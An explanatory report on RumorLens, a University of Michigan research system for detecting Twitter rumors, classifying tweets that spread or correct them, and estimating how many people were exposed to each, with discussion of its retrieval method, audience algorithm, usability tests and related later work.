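# RumorLens: a tool for tracking how far rumors and their corrections spread on Twitter

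## What RumorLens was built to do

RumorLens was a set of software tools for measuring how far a rumor and its corrections had spread on Twitter, and how many people could have seen both. Paul Resnick, Samuel Carton and colleagues at the University of Michigan School of Information developed it between about 2013 and 2015, mainly for journalists. Their main finding was that corrections usually missed the people the rumor had reached.

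That finding depends on who is counted. Most tools for studying how messages spread through social media tracked the senders: who posted, when, and who passed the message on. Carton, Adar and colleagues (2015) argued in *Audience Analysis for Competing Memes in Social Media* for counting the people on the receiving end, which they called audience analysis. Far more people can be exposed to a rumor than post about it. In November 2013 a music publication, the Rap Insider, ran a satirical piece whose headline had the rapper Jay-Z "found dead inside at 43", a joke about his artistic integrity. Some Twitter users took it as news of his death and repeated it, while others posted that it was a hoax. Resnick, Carton and colleagues (2014), in *RumorLens*, the paper describing the whole system, collected 616 tweets about the story, but nearly 900,000 people followed at least one of the accounts that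 posted them.

### Twitter in 2013 and 2014

Twitter users chose which accounts to follow, and tweets from those accounts (messages of up to 140 characters) appeared in their feeds. Following was one-way, so a singer could have millions of followers and follow nobody back. Anyone could also retweet a message to their own followers, so a false report could spread well beyond the audience of the person who started it. Resnick (2014), writing in *American Journalism Review*, put the traffic at more than 400 million tweets on a typical day.

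Researchers saw only part of Twitter's traffic. The Michigan team received the Garden Hose, a real-time stream containing a 10% sample of all tweets. To find more tweets on a particular subject, they had to query a search service and rely on its results. Twitter also let outside programs retrieve the follower lists of public accounts, but it limited how often they could make requests, so collecting lists for thousands of authors was slow. The public data didn't show who had read a tweet.

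These limits explain much of the design. A tenth of all tweets is enough to notice a sizable rumor but not to add up its audience, because about nine in ten of the relevant tweets would be missing, and the author of one of them might have a million followers. The team therefore needed one method for spotting rumors and another for gathering their tweets.

### The basic terms

The team defines a rumor as a disputed statement that someone could fact-check, whether it turns out true or false. A correction is a tweet that denies or debunks the rumor. The label depends on what the tweet asserts, so a mistaken denial of a true rumor would also count as a correction, even though the word suggests that the denial is right. Carton and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study by picking only rumors that had proved false.

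In RumorLens, a person is exposed to a tweet if they follow someone who posted it, whether or not they saw it. All its audience figures are therefore estimates of how many people could have seen the tweets.

Precision and recall come from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of retrieved or flagged items that are what the searcher wanted, and recall is the share of all the wanted items that the search found. If there are 1,000 tweets about a rumor, and a search returns 500 tweets of which 400 are about it, precision is 80% (400 of 500) and recall is 40% (400 of 1,000). Low recall is acceptable for somebody who wants one good answer, but not for somebody comparing two audiences, particularly if the missing tweets lean to one side. Resnick and colleagues gave an example from the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, where a journalist who tracked the hashtag #IfTheyGunnedMeDown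 might never come across the many users posting roughly the opposite sentiment under #WeAreDarrenWilson. Li, Wang and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *ReQ-ReC*, the team's paper on retrieval, that medical and legal searches also require high precision and high recall at once.

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. In RumorLens, the labels were "spreading the rumor", "correcting it" and "unrelated".

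### What journalists needed

Journalists then tracked rumors on Twitter largely by hand. They watched their own feeds or searched for generic terms related to a controversy, then sifted through text and video for what looked like distinct claims. Finding them depended a lot on luck. Fact-checking sites such as Snopes, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org took suggestions from the public, but their staff chose which claims to investigate and checked them with little help from software.

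Resnick and colleagues set out four things that tools should do for journalists. The first was to help them discover a rumor within minutes or hours of its start instead of days. "By the time a rumor gets to Snopes, it's often too late," said Qiaozhu Mei, the team's specialist in text mining, in a University of Michigan news release about the project, *Rumor-detection software IDs disputed claims on Twitter* (2015). The release gives an example from April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The stock market fell by more than 140 points within minutes, before the agency or the White House could correct the report, and recovered just as quickly.

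Journalists also needed to judge whether a rumor had reached a big enough audience to be worth a story, since a rumor that looks alarming in search results may have reached hardly anyone. Carton and colleagues added that a reporter might check whether most tweets about a rumor were already corrections, which would make it less newsworthy.

A third need was easy access to tweets arguing for and against the claim, as a starting point for checking it. The last was an analysis of how large the audiences of the rumor and the correction were, how much they overlapped, and which individuals had spread each. A journalist could include the results in an article or use them to choose people to interview.

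It is hard to tell how closely this list follows what reporters had asked for. According to an undated profile of Carton by the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI), the group was interviewing journalists to work out its questions. Resnick and colleagues report no results from those interviews and present the four needs as their own view of what would help.

### Three components, and the people between them

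RumorLens had three components. The detector scanned the Garden Hose for clusters of similar tweets in which users questioned a claim, and ranked these clusters as candidate rumors. The retriever gathered the tweets about one chosen rumor, and its classifier sorted them into tweets that spread the rumor, tweets that corrected it and unrelated tweets. The visualization used follower lists to estimate who had been exposed to the rumor and who to its correction, and displayed the result in diagrams that an analyst could explore.

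RumorLens needed people at three points. The detector found about 90 candidate rumors a day during a fairly uneventful month, most of them about celebrities, and someone had to decide which were interesting enough to pursue. Someone then had to read and label about 200 tweets for each chosen rumor to train the classifier. Finally, an analyst had to interpret the diagrams. Resnick thought that professional or citizen journalists could quite easily assess a hundred or so candidates a day, whereas nobody could read 400 million tweets.

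No part of the system determined whether a rumor was true. The detector picked up signs of doubt, but people sometimes doubt true claims. The classifier sorted tweets only by the side they took. Resnick said explicitly that journalists would still have to investigate contested claims themselves. RumorLens could show them the arguments on both sides, which only partly met the third need.

### People, money and papers

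The largest grant behind the work came from the US National Science Foundation. Resnick's CV lists it as $749,994 from July 2010 to June 2015, titled "Assessing Information Credibility without Authoritative Sources", with Mei as project director and Resnick among the co-investigators. The grant began some years before RumorLens and also paid for other work. According to the university's news release, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funder, also funded part of the detection work.

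Google's contribution was smaller but named RumorLens specifically. In the fall of 2013, the company invited academics to propose projects in computational journalism, meaning software for finding, checking or telling news stories. Bharat (2014), in *Google Award Program stimulates Journalism and CS collaboration*, announced five winners, including Resnick, on February 19, 2014. Each award was $60,000 in cash and $20,000 in computing credits on Google's cloud service.

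Accounts differ slightly on who led the project. Google gave its award to Resnick, who is first author of the 2014 overview paper. UMSI described the project as the work of Mei's research group, with three graduate students working on it, and said Carton's part was the visualization. The author lists suggest a shared effort whose contributors changed from paper to paper. Souneil Park of Telefonica Research, Yuncheng Shen and Nicole Zeffer co-wrote the overview paper, Eytan Adar joined for the audience analysis, and Zhe Zhao, a doctoral student, was first author of the paper on detection.

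The team published the parts separately. The retrieval method appeared in 2014 at SIGIR, the main academic conference on search. Resnick and colleagues presented the overview that year at the Computation + Journalism Symposium, a meeting of reporters and computer scientists. In May 2015, Zhao, Resnick and Mei described the detector in *Enquiring Minds* at the World Wide Web Conference in Florence. The audience paper followed at the 2015 International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media.

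### The public site

Resnick and colleagues wanted RumorLens to become the core of a web community for journalists, social scientists and anyone else with a lasting interest in online misinformation. Their prototype page showed each candidate rumor in a box with a couple of sample tweets and an indicator of progress in retrieval and classification. Visitors would vote a candidate up or down according to whether they thought it deserved further investigation. Reddit uses similar voting, but its users find and submit the stories, whereas RumorLens's detector would supply the candidates. The votes would also serve as feedback for the detector, which the team expected to become more accurate as votes accumulated.

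RumorLens relied on volunteers. Resnick and colleagues called it plausible that journalists and enthusiasts would give their time, because little labor was needed, but nobody had yet tried to recruit them. Resnick ended his October 2014 article for journalists by asking what professionals might be willing to do and how to find citizen journalists to do the rest.

In May 2015, the University of Michigan expected the site to open within a couple of months as a Snopes-like community, where algorithms would flag potential rumors and members would check them. There is no known later report that the site opened or that a newsroom used RumorLens.

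RumorLens appears to have remained a prototype. Adar's project page for the audience paper by Carton and colleagues includes a link labeled as a demo site, so some version of the display was probably online around 2015. In the paper, the team could imagine journalists using the tool, but they tested its usability with 31 undergraduates. Karmakharm, Aletras and Bontcheva (2019) still listed RumorLens as a prototype in *Journalist-in-the-Loop*. They had built their own rumor tool at the University of Sheffield, and they wrote that RumorLens's good retrieval results, which came from keeping a person in the learning loop, had prompted them to extend that approach to other kinds of rumor analysis.

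Resnick went on to build other public monitors of misinformation. His homepage lists the Iffy Quotient, which measured how much attention dubious news sites received on Facebook and Twitter from 2018 to 2025, and a monitor of Community Notes, the system through which users of X (formerly Twitter) attach context to posts. It does not list RumorLens, though the tool could still have launched briefly or quietly in 2015. The team's reasons for not taking the project further are not on record.

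### One name for several things

The meaning of the name RumorLens changed even within the Michigan project. In Google's February 2014 announcement, it meant a tool that started from one or a few example tweets supplied by the journalist, retrieved and classified the rest, and showed the audience sizes. The announcement did not mention a detector. By the symposium later that year, the name covered the whole pipeline, including the detector. In the 2015 audience paper, it covered only the exposure calculation and the display. Carton and colleagues wrote there that journalists would need other tools to retrieve and classify the tweets, and named the team's own retrieval system as one.

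The students in the RumorLens usability test answered questions about a rumor whose tweets the team had already collected and labeled. Their scores are therefore evidence about the display, but not about how well the detector could find rumors or the classifier could sort tweets.

*RumorLens* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presented an unrelated visual system of the same name for administrators of social media platforms, who have to decide what to do about large numbers of suspected rumors. The group was based mainly at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China and had no members in common with the Michigan team. It spent four months working out requirements with staff from the Chinese internet companies Sohu, NetEase and TouTiao. Its data came from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, and covered 936 suspected rumors from December 2019 to December 2020, with about 80,000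 retweets and comments. Other users or automatic detectors had already flagged these posts, and the system was meant to help an administrator reach a verdict on each. The Michigan designers had left that decision outside their software.

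## Finding a rumor and labeling its tweets

An analyst using the Michigan system started with a stream of tweets and no particular rumor in mind. Zhao, Resnick and Mei based the detector on the observation that when a doubtful claim spreads, some Twitter users publicly question it. Their questions, such as "Is this true?", use similar words whatever the claim, so software can search for them without knowing the topic. A tweet that questions a claim without denying it is called an enquiry tweet.

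### From doubting phrases to candidate rumors

In the first of its five steps, the detector picked out tweets that contained a phrase from a short list. "Is that true", "really?", "unconfirmed" and drawn-out forms of "what?!" signaled an enquiry, while "rumor", "debunk" and "that is not true" signaled a correction. Zhao and colleagues had derived the phrases from tweets about five older rumors. Qazvinian, Rosengren and colleagues had labeled those tweets for *Rumor has it* (2011).

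The software then grouped near-duplicates by splitting each tweet into overlapping three-word sequences. For each pair of tweets, it divided the number of sequences they shared by the number that occurred in either. It linked pairs that scored at least 0.6, and three linked tweets were enough to form a cluster. "Is it true that Jay-Z died" and "Is it true that Jay-Z died last night" share four of six sequences, or 0.67, so the software links them. "Jay-Z died last night? Is that true" has the same meaning as the longer tweet but shares only two of nine sequences with it because the word order differs, so the software leaves it out.

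In the third step, the detector extracted the statement that a cluster's tweets had in common. It then used that statement to add tweets that made the same claim without any sign of doubt. Finally, it ranked the clusters by 13 features, including the share of tweets with a doubting phrase, the length of the tweets, and how many links, hashtags and retweets they contained.

The phrases matched only 572 of the 3,423 labeled tweets they were meant to catch, about 17%. This recall is low, but the detector needed only three similar tweets per rumor, and a large rumor attracts many more doubting tweets than that. Suppose each doubting tweet independently has a one-in-six chance of containing a listed phrase. The chance of at least three matches is then about 90% with 30 such tweets and about 6% with six. The real odds were worse, since the matching tweets also had to resemble one another and the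 live detector saw only a tenth of Twitter's traffic. Still, the low recall mostly caused the detector to miss small rumors.

Zhao and colleagues found 110 rumors when they ran the detector on tweets about the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, compared with 71 when they started from trending topics. In the everyday Garden Hose stream, about a third of the top 50 candidates each day were rumors, and over 70% of the top ten. The detector could also find rumors early. On average, three enquiry tweets had appeared 9.6 minutes after a rumor's first tweet, and three corrections 236.7 minutes later, so a detector that waited for corrections would have been nearly four hours slower. These are the times at which the evidence existed in stored data, and a journalist would still have had to be looking at the list to notice a rumor that early.

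The table in the detection paper lists 350 candidates from seven days, of which people had confirmed 92 as rumors, or about 13 a day. The figure of about 90 a day in Resnick's article counts unjudged candidates.

### The rumors nobody questions

The team could not measure what share of all rumors the detector found, because nobody had a list of all rumors. Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter (2016), in *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media*, came closer to having one. Journalists working with them read 5,802 tweets that had each been retweeted at least 100 times, from five news events, and marked 1,972 as rumors. The researchers then flagged every tweet with at least one reply containing a phrase from the Michigan list. This method had a precision of 41% and a recall of 6.5%.

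This test was harsh on the detector. It left out the clustering step and ignored doubts voiced in separate tweets rather than replies. The journalists also counted anything unverified at the time of posting as a rumor, whether or not anyone disputed it. But even in a fairer test, a detector that looks for doubt would miss falsehoods that sound plausible. In one of the journalists' examples, tweets during the Ferguson unrest reported that police had shot Michael Brown ten times. The public didn't question the number, though the media treated it as unconfirmed, and the autopsy later found that he had been shot six times. The detector probably also favors rumors that attract corrections, since some of the people who publicly question a claim are likely to go on to deny it.

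Zubiaga and colleagues got much better results, 67% precision and 56% recall, with a model that classified each tweet using the earlier tweets about the same event and did not need replies.

### Two loops for collecting tweets

Once someone had picked a candidate rumor, the task was to collect every tweet about it through a search service that returned a limited number of results per query. The usual technique was relevance feedback, in which a person marks some results as relevant or irrelevant and the software writes a new query to replace the old one. Because each new query has to find the good results again as well as add to them, it can't differ much from the last one.

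Li and colleagues' system, ReQ-ReC (short for ReQuery-ReClassify), pooled the results of all its queries and trained a classifier to pick out the relevant tweets. Each new query only needed to find relevant tweets that earlier ones had missed, which raised recall. It could also return many irrelevant tweets, because the classifier would remove them and restore precision.

In the inner loop, a person labeled ten tweets at a time and the software retrained the classifier after each batch. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a standard method that gives every word a weight and scores each tweet by the formula

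score = w · x + b

where x records which words the tweet contains, w holds the weights and b is a constant. A positive score means relevant and a negative one irrelevant, so the boundary lies at zero. Training picks the weights that separate the two kinds of labeled example by the widest margin it can.

The software used these scores to choose the next ten tweets to show the person. It picked the five closest to zero on each side, where the classifier was least certain. This approach, called active learning, is useful because a label for a tweet near the boundary can move the boundary, whereas a label for one with an extreme score would probably confirm what the classifier already predicts. Uncertainty can't guide the choice before there are any labels, and it is not a very good guide just after a new query has filled the pool with unfamiliar tweets, so in both cases the software took the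 first batch from the top of the search results.

When further labels hardly changed the classifier's ranking of the pool, the outer loop produced another query. It used an old formula known as Rocchio's method:

new query = α × original query + β × average relevant tweet − γ × average irrelevant tweet

Here each query or tweet is a list of word weights, and α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The best-performing version changed the middle term to average only the relevant tweets in the lower half of the search results, counting down to the lowest-ranked relevant tweet. If that tweet was at position 1,000, only relevant tweets below position 500 contributed. Li and colleagues borrowed the idea from sociology, where acquaintances often bring news that close friends don't have. Relevant tweets near the top of the results mostly repeat the query's words, while those further down may contain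 the vocabulary of another group discussing the same subject.

The person could approve or edit each proposed query. The process ended when new queries stopped finding relevant tweets, or when the person decided to stop.

RumorLens kept only one query active at a time. In later work, *Multiple Queries as Bandit Arms* (Li, Resnick and Mei, 2016), the team kept several active in parallel and ran the ones returning the most relevant results more often. This worked better than a single combined query under the same limits on requests.

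### Two hundred labels for one rumor

In RumorLens, a person labeled about 200 tweets for each rumor, in about 20 batches of ten. In an invented example based on the Jay-Z hoax, a search for "Jay-Z dead" returns "RIP Jay-Z, can't believe it" (spreading), "Jay-Z is fine, people, it's satire" (correcting) and "my phone died during the Jay-Z show" (unrelated). After a few batches, words such as "phone" count as evidence that a tweet is unrelated, and the person sees harder cases. A later query might add "found dead inside" or "hoax", and the second could find tweets that mock believers without using the word "dead".

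Some tweets, such as "Wait, did Jay-Z die??", fit none of the labels because they are about the rumor but neither assert nor deny it. The RumorLens papers give no rule for labeling such questions, even though the detector depends on them. Labeling the tweet as unrelated leaves its audience out of the count, while labeling it as spreading counts someone who doubts the rumor as a spreader.

The classifier mattered more for larger rumors. The Jay-Z collection had just over 600 tweets, so 200 labels could cover up to a third of it. Carton and colleagues used ReQ-ReC for eight of the nine rumors in their case study, and the largest had more than 12,000 tweets. For that rumor, 200 labels covered less than 2% of the tweets, and the classifier labeled nearly all the rest.

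### How well the retrieval worked

Li and colleagues tested ReQ-ReC on five collections that other researchers had built for comparing search methods: two of tweets, one of news articles, one of newsgroup posts and one of about 500 million web pages. To simulate a person's labels, the software used the relevance judgments that came with each collection, looking up at most 300 per topic.

The main measure was R-precision. If a topic has R relevant documents, R-precision is the share of relevant ones among the first R in the system's ranking. At that point precision and recall are equal, so a system can't score well by sacrificing one for the other. On the larger tweet collection, with about 243 million tweets from 2013, the scores rose as the team added the parts of the method:

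| Method | R-precision |
|---|---|
| Original search, no labels | 0.268 |
| Repeated relevance feedback (the baseline) | 0.532 |
| Pooled results, with a classifier applied at the end | 0.568 |
| Classifier also chooses what to label | 0.653 |
| Diversified queries as well | 0.675 |

Most of the gain over the baseline came with active learning. The full method also outperformed the baseline on the other four collections, by 20% to 33% on three of them and by 125% on the web pages, where the baseline did badly.

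Relevance feedback outperformed Li and colleagues' method until the simulated person had given about 50 labels on the news collection and 90 on the tweets, and diversified queries began to help only at around 150. RumorLens uses 200 labels, which is more than any of these thresholds but fewer than the 300 used for the published scores. The rankings behind those scores also place tweets already labeled relevant at the top, so the scores partly reflect the labeling itself. Li and colleagues checked for this by scoring only the unlabeled documents, and their method still performed better.

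Resnick and colleagues said RumorLens could retrieve "almost all the tweets" about a rumor, which is hard to reconcile with an R-precision of 0.675. On that benchmark, nearly a third of the relevant tweets were missing from the top R results, where R is the number of relevant tweets. Rumors may be easier to retrieve than the benchmark's topics because people repeat them in similar words. The benchmark also counted every unjudged tweet as irrelevant, which lowers the score. But the team published no recall figure for an actual rumor.

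### The accuracy that is missing

All of these tests measured how well the classifier identified relevant documents. None measured whether it could distinguish tweets spreading a claim from tweets denying it, which the audience comparison requires. Resnick wrote that the system achieved "high accuracy" with about 200 labels but gave no figure, and neither RumorLens paper reports how accurately it separated the two kinds of tweets. The papers also don't explain how the team extended a two-way classifier to three labels.

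Separating tweets that spread the rumor from tweets that correct it is probably harder, because a correction usually repeats the rumor to deny it and so shares most of its words. A classifier that weighs single words can learn that "hoax" and "fake" mark corrections, but it will tend to misclassify sarcasm and tweets like "people say this is a hoax but it's real".

A small example shows what errors would do to the result. Suppose the tweets spreading a rumor reach 100,000 people. Ten correction tweets each reach 2,000 others, with no overlap among the ten audiences, and 500 of each 2,000 also follow someone who spread the rumor. Now let the classifier mistake five of the ten corrections for rumor tweets:

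| | Correct labels | Five corrections mislabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the rumor | 100,000 | 107,500 |
| Exposed to a correction | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Exposed to both | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of the rumor's audience also exposed to a correction | 5% | 2.3% |

The mistake halves the corrections' audience and adds to the rumor's. This makes corrections look worse at reaching the right people than they were, which biases the results toward the team's main finding.

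Mislabeling rumor tweets as corrections can be just as damaging when a rumor has few corrections. If 9,500 tweets spread a rumor and 500 correct it, a classifier that gets 5% of each group wrong will label 475 rumor tweets as corrections and correctly label 475 real corrections. Half of the tweets labeled as corrections would then actually spread the rumor, making the corrections' reach look much too large. Mislabeling a tweet from one account with a million followers can also outweigh hundreds of other mistakes. Readers can't tell whether the published audience figures are biased toward the rumor or the correction without knowing how many errors of each kind there were.

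### Labeling stance with language models

Researchers now call this task stance detection, which means deciding what position a text takes toward a stated target. A text's tone is a poor guide to its stance. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. A language model can attempt the task from a written description of the labels, without training examples for the particular rumor.

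Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, tested models on almost the same three labels as RumorLens. They took 900 Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, and labeled each as belief, fact-check or other. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged over the three labels. The best language model working from descriptions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that they trained on labeled comments, reached 0.62. Both did worst on belief, with 0.34 for Haiku and 0.52 for RoBERTa, because people who accept a claim often just react to it with anger or a joke. Missing those comments in an audience count would make the rumor's reach look too small.

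These scores probably understate what language models can do. The commercial models, which the team ran in April 2026, were small or mid-sized, and stronger ones have appeared since. Some labels were also odd. For the claim that Donald Trump told Americans to inject bleach, ridicule of Trump counted as belief in the claim. A model was unlikely to label comments that way when its instructions were only to look for ones that spread misinformation. Clear rules seem to help. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centers, a language model with labeling rules written for the subject was nearly as consistent as human reviewers.

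Human labelers also disagree. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labeled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. In 94% of comparisons with an individual student, a language model came at least as close to the consensus as the student did. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on 83% of comments and disagreed mostly over what counted as "other". They seldom confused belief with fact-checking, except when a comment was sarcastic. That is mildly reassuring about the hand labels in RumorLens, so the classifier is the main concern.

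The closest modern counterpart is *Angry but Accurate* (Choi and Ferrara, 2026), which labeled tweets at a scale that the Michigan team could not have attempted. Choi and Ferrara took 15,374 false claims about COVID-19, retrieved 100 tweets for each from a large archive, and used a trained model to label every pair of claim and tweet. After they removed duplicates, neutral tweets and contradictory cases, 195,922 tweets supported a false claim and 68,815 opposed one. They also reported the model's performance on test data, which RumorLens lacks, with an F1 of 0.78 for support and 0.75 for opposition. Because they retrieved a fixed 100 tweets per claim and did not try to find them all, their method is suitable for comparing the two sides' language but not for measuring one rumor's total audience.

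Replies are still hard to label with any of these methods, because "that's nonsense" may attack the rumor or its correction. *TruthStance* (2026), a dataset of conversations on the social network Truth Social, labels each reply as for, against or neutral toward the message directly above it, then works back up the thread to find the reply's stance toward the original post. A neutral reply breaks the chain, so the method drops everything beneath it.

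If someone rebuilt RumorLens today, a language model could label every retrieved tweet. The 200 or so hand labels would then be most useful as a test set for measuring the model's errors on rumor tweets and on corrections, before anyone counted followers.

### WiseDex

Resnick returned to the problem of finding every post about a claim when he directed WiseDex, a project that joined the US National Science Foundation's Convergence Accelerator in 2021 and received funding from it. WiseDex was meant for the staff who enforce misinformation rules at companies such as Twitter and TikTok. They already searched for harmful posts by keyword and passed the results to human reviewers, but enforcement was uneven, especially in languages other than English.

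WiseDex planned to give them a database of claim profiles. According to *Enabling Fast, Comprehensive Misinformation Enforcement*, a summary of the proposal, each profile would hold search terms in several languages and examples with explanations, to help reviewers decide quickly and consistently. As in ReQ-ReC, broad searches would supply recall, but reviewers would supply precision in place of a classifier. Unlike RumorLens, WiseDex also included a judgment on the claim itself. A subject expert would assemble the evidence, and a jury of ordinary people would decide whether the claim broke a platform's policy.

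The team planned to produce 400 profiles in English and Spanish in the first year and 1,000 more in the second, but the foundation did not fund that phase. The team continued to work on its method for generating search terms and its research on juries for a time. The project ended in 2023, according to WiseDex's archived website.

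## Counting who was exposed to the rumor and the correction

Labeling the tweets gave the analyst one set that spread the rumor and another that corrected it. The number of tweets in each set is a poor measure of its audience, because one tweet may go out to 20 followers and another to two million.

TwitterTrails, a web tool from the same period, let analysts trace and measure a rumor's spread by studying only the senders of tweets. *Investigating Rumor Propagation with TwitterTrails* (Finn, Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2014) described how a user entered one suspicious tweet and some keywords, and within minutes received charts of who had started the story and who had passed it on. The tool measured spread with an h-index, borrowed from citation analysis. A story scored 20 if 20 of its tweets had at least 20 retweets each. The skepticism score was the h-index of the tweets denying the story divided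 by the h-index of the other tweets.

TwitterTrails was fast because it did not need follower lists. But its h-index was based on retweets, so a tweet that a million people received and nobody retweeted added nothing to it. One of its charts showed tweet authors' follower counts, but TwitterTrails did not calculate how many different people followed them in total.

In one RumorLens case, a Spanish sports reporter posted a picture in March 2014 of what looked like a plane in the sea off the Canary Islands but was actually a tugboat. 554 users retweeted the reporter and 236 retweeted an account that denied the story, with little overlap between them. Finn and colleagues inferred that each group had heard only one version. But someone may read both versions and retweet only one, so the retweet counts can't confirm this. The data also leave out people who read either version but retweeted nothing,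 who are probably the great majority.

### Keeping track of each person

RumorLens started with the labeled tweets and a list of the followers of everyone who had posted one. Carton and colleagues wrote an algorithm that went through the tweets in time order and tracked each person's state. For each tweet, it looked up the author's followers and updated the state of anyone for whom its content was new. It then recorded the tweet's marginal impact, which is the number of people who made each kind of state change.

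There are seven states. Everyone begins with no exposure, and the moves go in one direction only:

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| No exposure | Exposed to rumor, exposed to correction, tweeted rumor, tweeted correction |
| Exposed to rumor | Exposed to both, tweeted rumor, tweeted correction |
| Exposed to correction | Exposed to both, tweeted rumor, tweeted correction |
| Exposed to both | Tweeted rumor, tweeted correction |
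| Tweeted rumor | Tweeted both |
| Tweeted correction | Tweeted both |
| Tweeted both | None |

That makes 14 possible transitions. Carton and colleagues give only the total, but the list follows from their rules. For instance, nobody can go directly from being exposed to neither the rumor nor the correction to being exposed to both, because each tweet has only one label.

Suppose Ann tweets a rumor to followers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ben then tweets it to followers 3, 4 and 5, and Cy tweets a correction to followers 4 and 6. Finally, follower 4 tweets the rumor. Assume that Ann, Ben and Cy don't follow one another and that follower 4 has no followers.

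| Tweet | Followers who change state | Followers who stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, rumor | 1, 2, 3, 4: no exposure → exposed to rumor | none |
| Ben, rumor | 5: no exposure → exposed to rumor | 3, 4 |
| Cy, correction | 4: exposed to rumor → exposed to both; 6: no exposure → exposed to correction | none |
| Follower 4, rumor | none (4, now an author: exposed to both → tweeted rumor) | none |

Ann, Ben and Cy also move straight from no exposure to having tweeted. Ann's and Ben's follower counts add up to seven exposures to the rumor, but only five distinct followers received it. One of those five (20%) also received the correction.

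Ben has three followers but a marginal impact of one, because Ann's tweet had already reached the other two. If Ben had tweeted first, his impact would have been three and Ann's two. The total is five in either order, but whoever tweets first gets credit for the followers they share, so a list of the most influential tweets favors people who posted early.

The algorithm looks at each follower of each tweet's author once, so its running time is proportional to n × d, where n is the number of tweets and d is the average number of followers per author. For most rumors in the study, this meant a few million or tens of millions of lookups, which a computer can do quickly, but downloading the follower lists was slow.

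The output was a table with one row per tweet and one column per transition. In one published row, a rumor tweet reached 781 people who had been exposed to neither the rumor nor the correction, and eight who had been exposed only to the correction. A browser could load thousands of these rows and add them up instantly for any period, without holding the records of millions of people. Because the rows didn't identify individuals, an analyst could count how many people became exposed to both the rumor and the correction on a given afternoon, but not how many of them had been exposed to neither when the afternoon began.

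### The error in adding up followers

Carton and colleagues compared their count of distinct people with the simple sum of follower counts for ten rumors. The sum was always too high, though by very different amounts:

| Rumor | Distinct people exposed | Summed follower counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian meteor | 1,661,729 | 1,772,952 | 1.07 |
| Jay-Z's death | 562,263 | 788,552 | 1.40 |
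| Facebook pages created early | 7,765,743 | 14,588,797 | 1.88 |
| Man on the roof | 7,363,057 | 22,599,367 | 3.07 |
| HIV in Greece | 3,971,845 | 15,157,016 | 3.82 |

The sum for the HIV rumor is nearly four times the true count. That is an overestimate of about 282%, though they described it as up to nearly 400%.

The ratio varies so much that an analyst can't correct the sums by dividing them all by a typical ratio. The sums also rank the rumors in the wrong order. By summed followers, the HIV in Greece rumor had the second-largest audience of the ten, ahead of the claim that Facebook memorial pages for the Boston Marathon victims had existed before the bombing. By distinct people, the Greek rumor came sixth, with about half the audience of the Facebook rumor.

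Researchers still measure exposure by summing follower counts. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) adds up the author's follower count for every tweet in a set, so an account with a million followers that posts ten times adds ten million. This total is a reasonable measure of how many times a kind of message could have been delivered, but it doesn't show how many people received one.

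### Reading the Jay-Z hoax

RumorLens showed the results mainly in a Sankey diagram, a flow chart in which the width of each band shows how many people moved between two states. Exposure states were on the left and tweeting states on the right. A timeline showed every tweet as a vertical bar, blue for the rumor and red for the correction, and a side panel displayed the text of any tweet the analyst clicked.

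For the hoax about Jay-Z's death, the bands leading from no exposure show that roughly 550,000 people were exposed to the rumor first and roughly 350,000 to the correction first. The band from "exposed to rumor" to "exposed to both" was thin, so few of the 550,000 were later exposed to a correction from someone they followed.

The analyst could then drag a window along the timeline, and black bands inside the colored ones would show what had happened in that period. One four-hour window accounted for about half of the new exposures to the rumor and about half of those to the correction. Resnick and colleagues noted that the ratio of rumor to correction in those hours, about 3:2, was much the same as over the whole course of the hoax. The corrections therefore spread during the same few hours as the rumor, but mostly to different people.

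Clicking on a tweet showed its effect in bright red. One correction reached about 45,000 people who had been exposed to neither the rumor nor the correction, and its author had been exposed only to the correction. A second display, a network diagram, showed each tweet as a circle sized by its impact, with arrows to later tweets by the author's followers. It showed that a handful of prominent tweets had produced most of the burst, and that a cluster of like-minded accounts had all posted the correction in quick succession. Resnick and colleagues thought the cluster might be worth a closer look.

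The diagram's counts are also too weak to show whether people found the correction compelling. Of the people exposed to both versions, eight went on to tweet the rumor and four the correction, from which Carton and colleagues inferred that participants had not found the correction compelling. But 12 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time, and both counts leave out anyone whom the correction persuaded not to tweet.

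### Testing the displays on students

In the usability test, Carton and colleagues randomly assigned each of 31 undergraduates from an introductory course to use the Sankey diagram, the network diagram or the raw table of transitions. After a 15-minute tutorial, the students answered 18 multiple-choice questions about the Jay-Z hoax. Some questions were about its audience, such as how many people were exposed to both the rumor and the correction, and others were about individuals, such as who first tweeted the rumor. Students could also respond that a question was difficult or impossible to answer with their display.

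| Display | Audience questions answered | Accuracy when answered | Questions about individuals answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankey diagram | 99% | 85% | 14% | 50% |
| Raw table | 76% | 75% | 64% | 57% |
| Network diagram | 40% | 53% | 53% | 36% |

Sankey users attempted significantly more of the audience questions than table users and were faster, taking 52.5 seconds a question against 72.1. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but accuracy covers only the questions that students chose to answer. Multiplying the share of questions attempted by the accuracy shows that students got roughly 84% of all audience questions right with the Sankey diagram and 57% with the table.

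The gap was widest for questions about time. All ten Sankey users answered the question about how long it took for half of the correction's eventual audience to be exposed, and eight were right. Three of the ten table users answered it, and two were right.

The Sankey diagram shows crowds, so it was predictably almost useless for finding individuals. The network diagram was supposed to fill that gap, but it did no better than the sortable table, which makes the table the team's best display for a journalist looking for people to interview.

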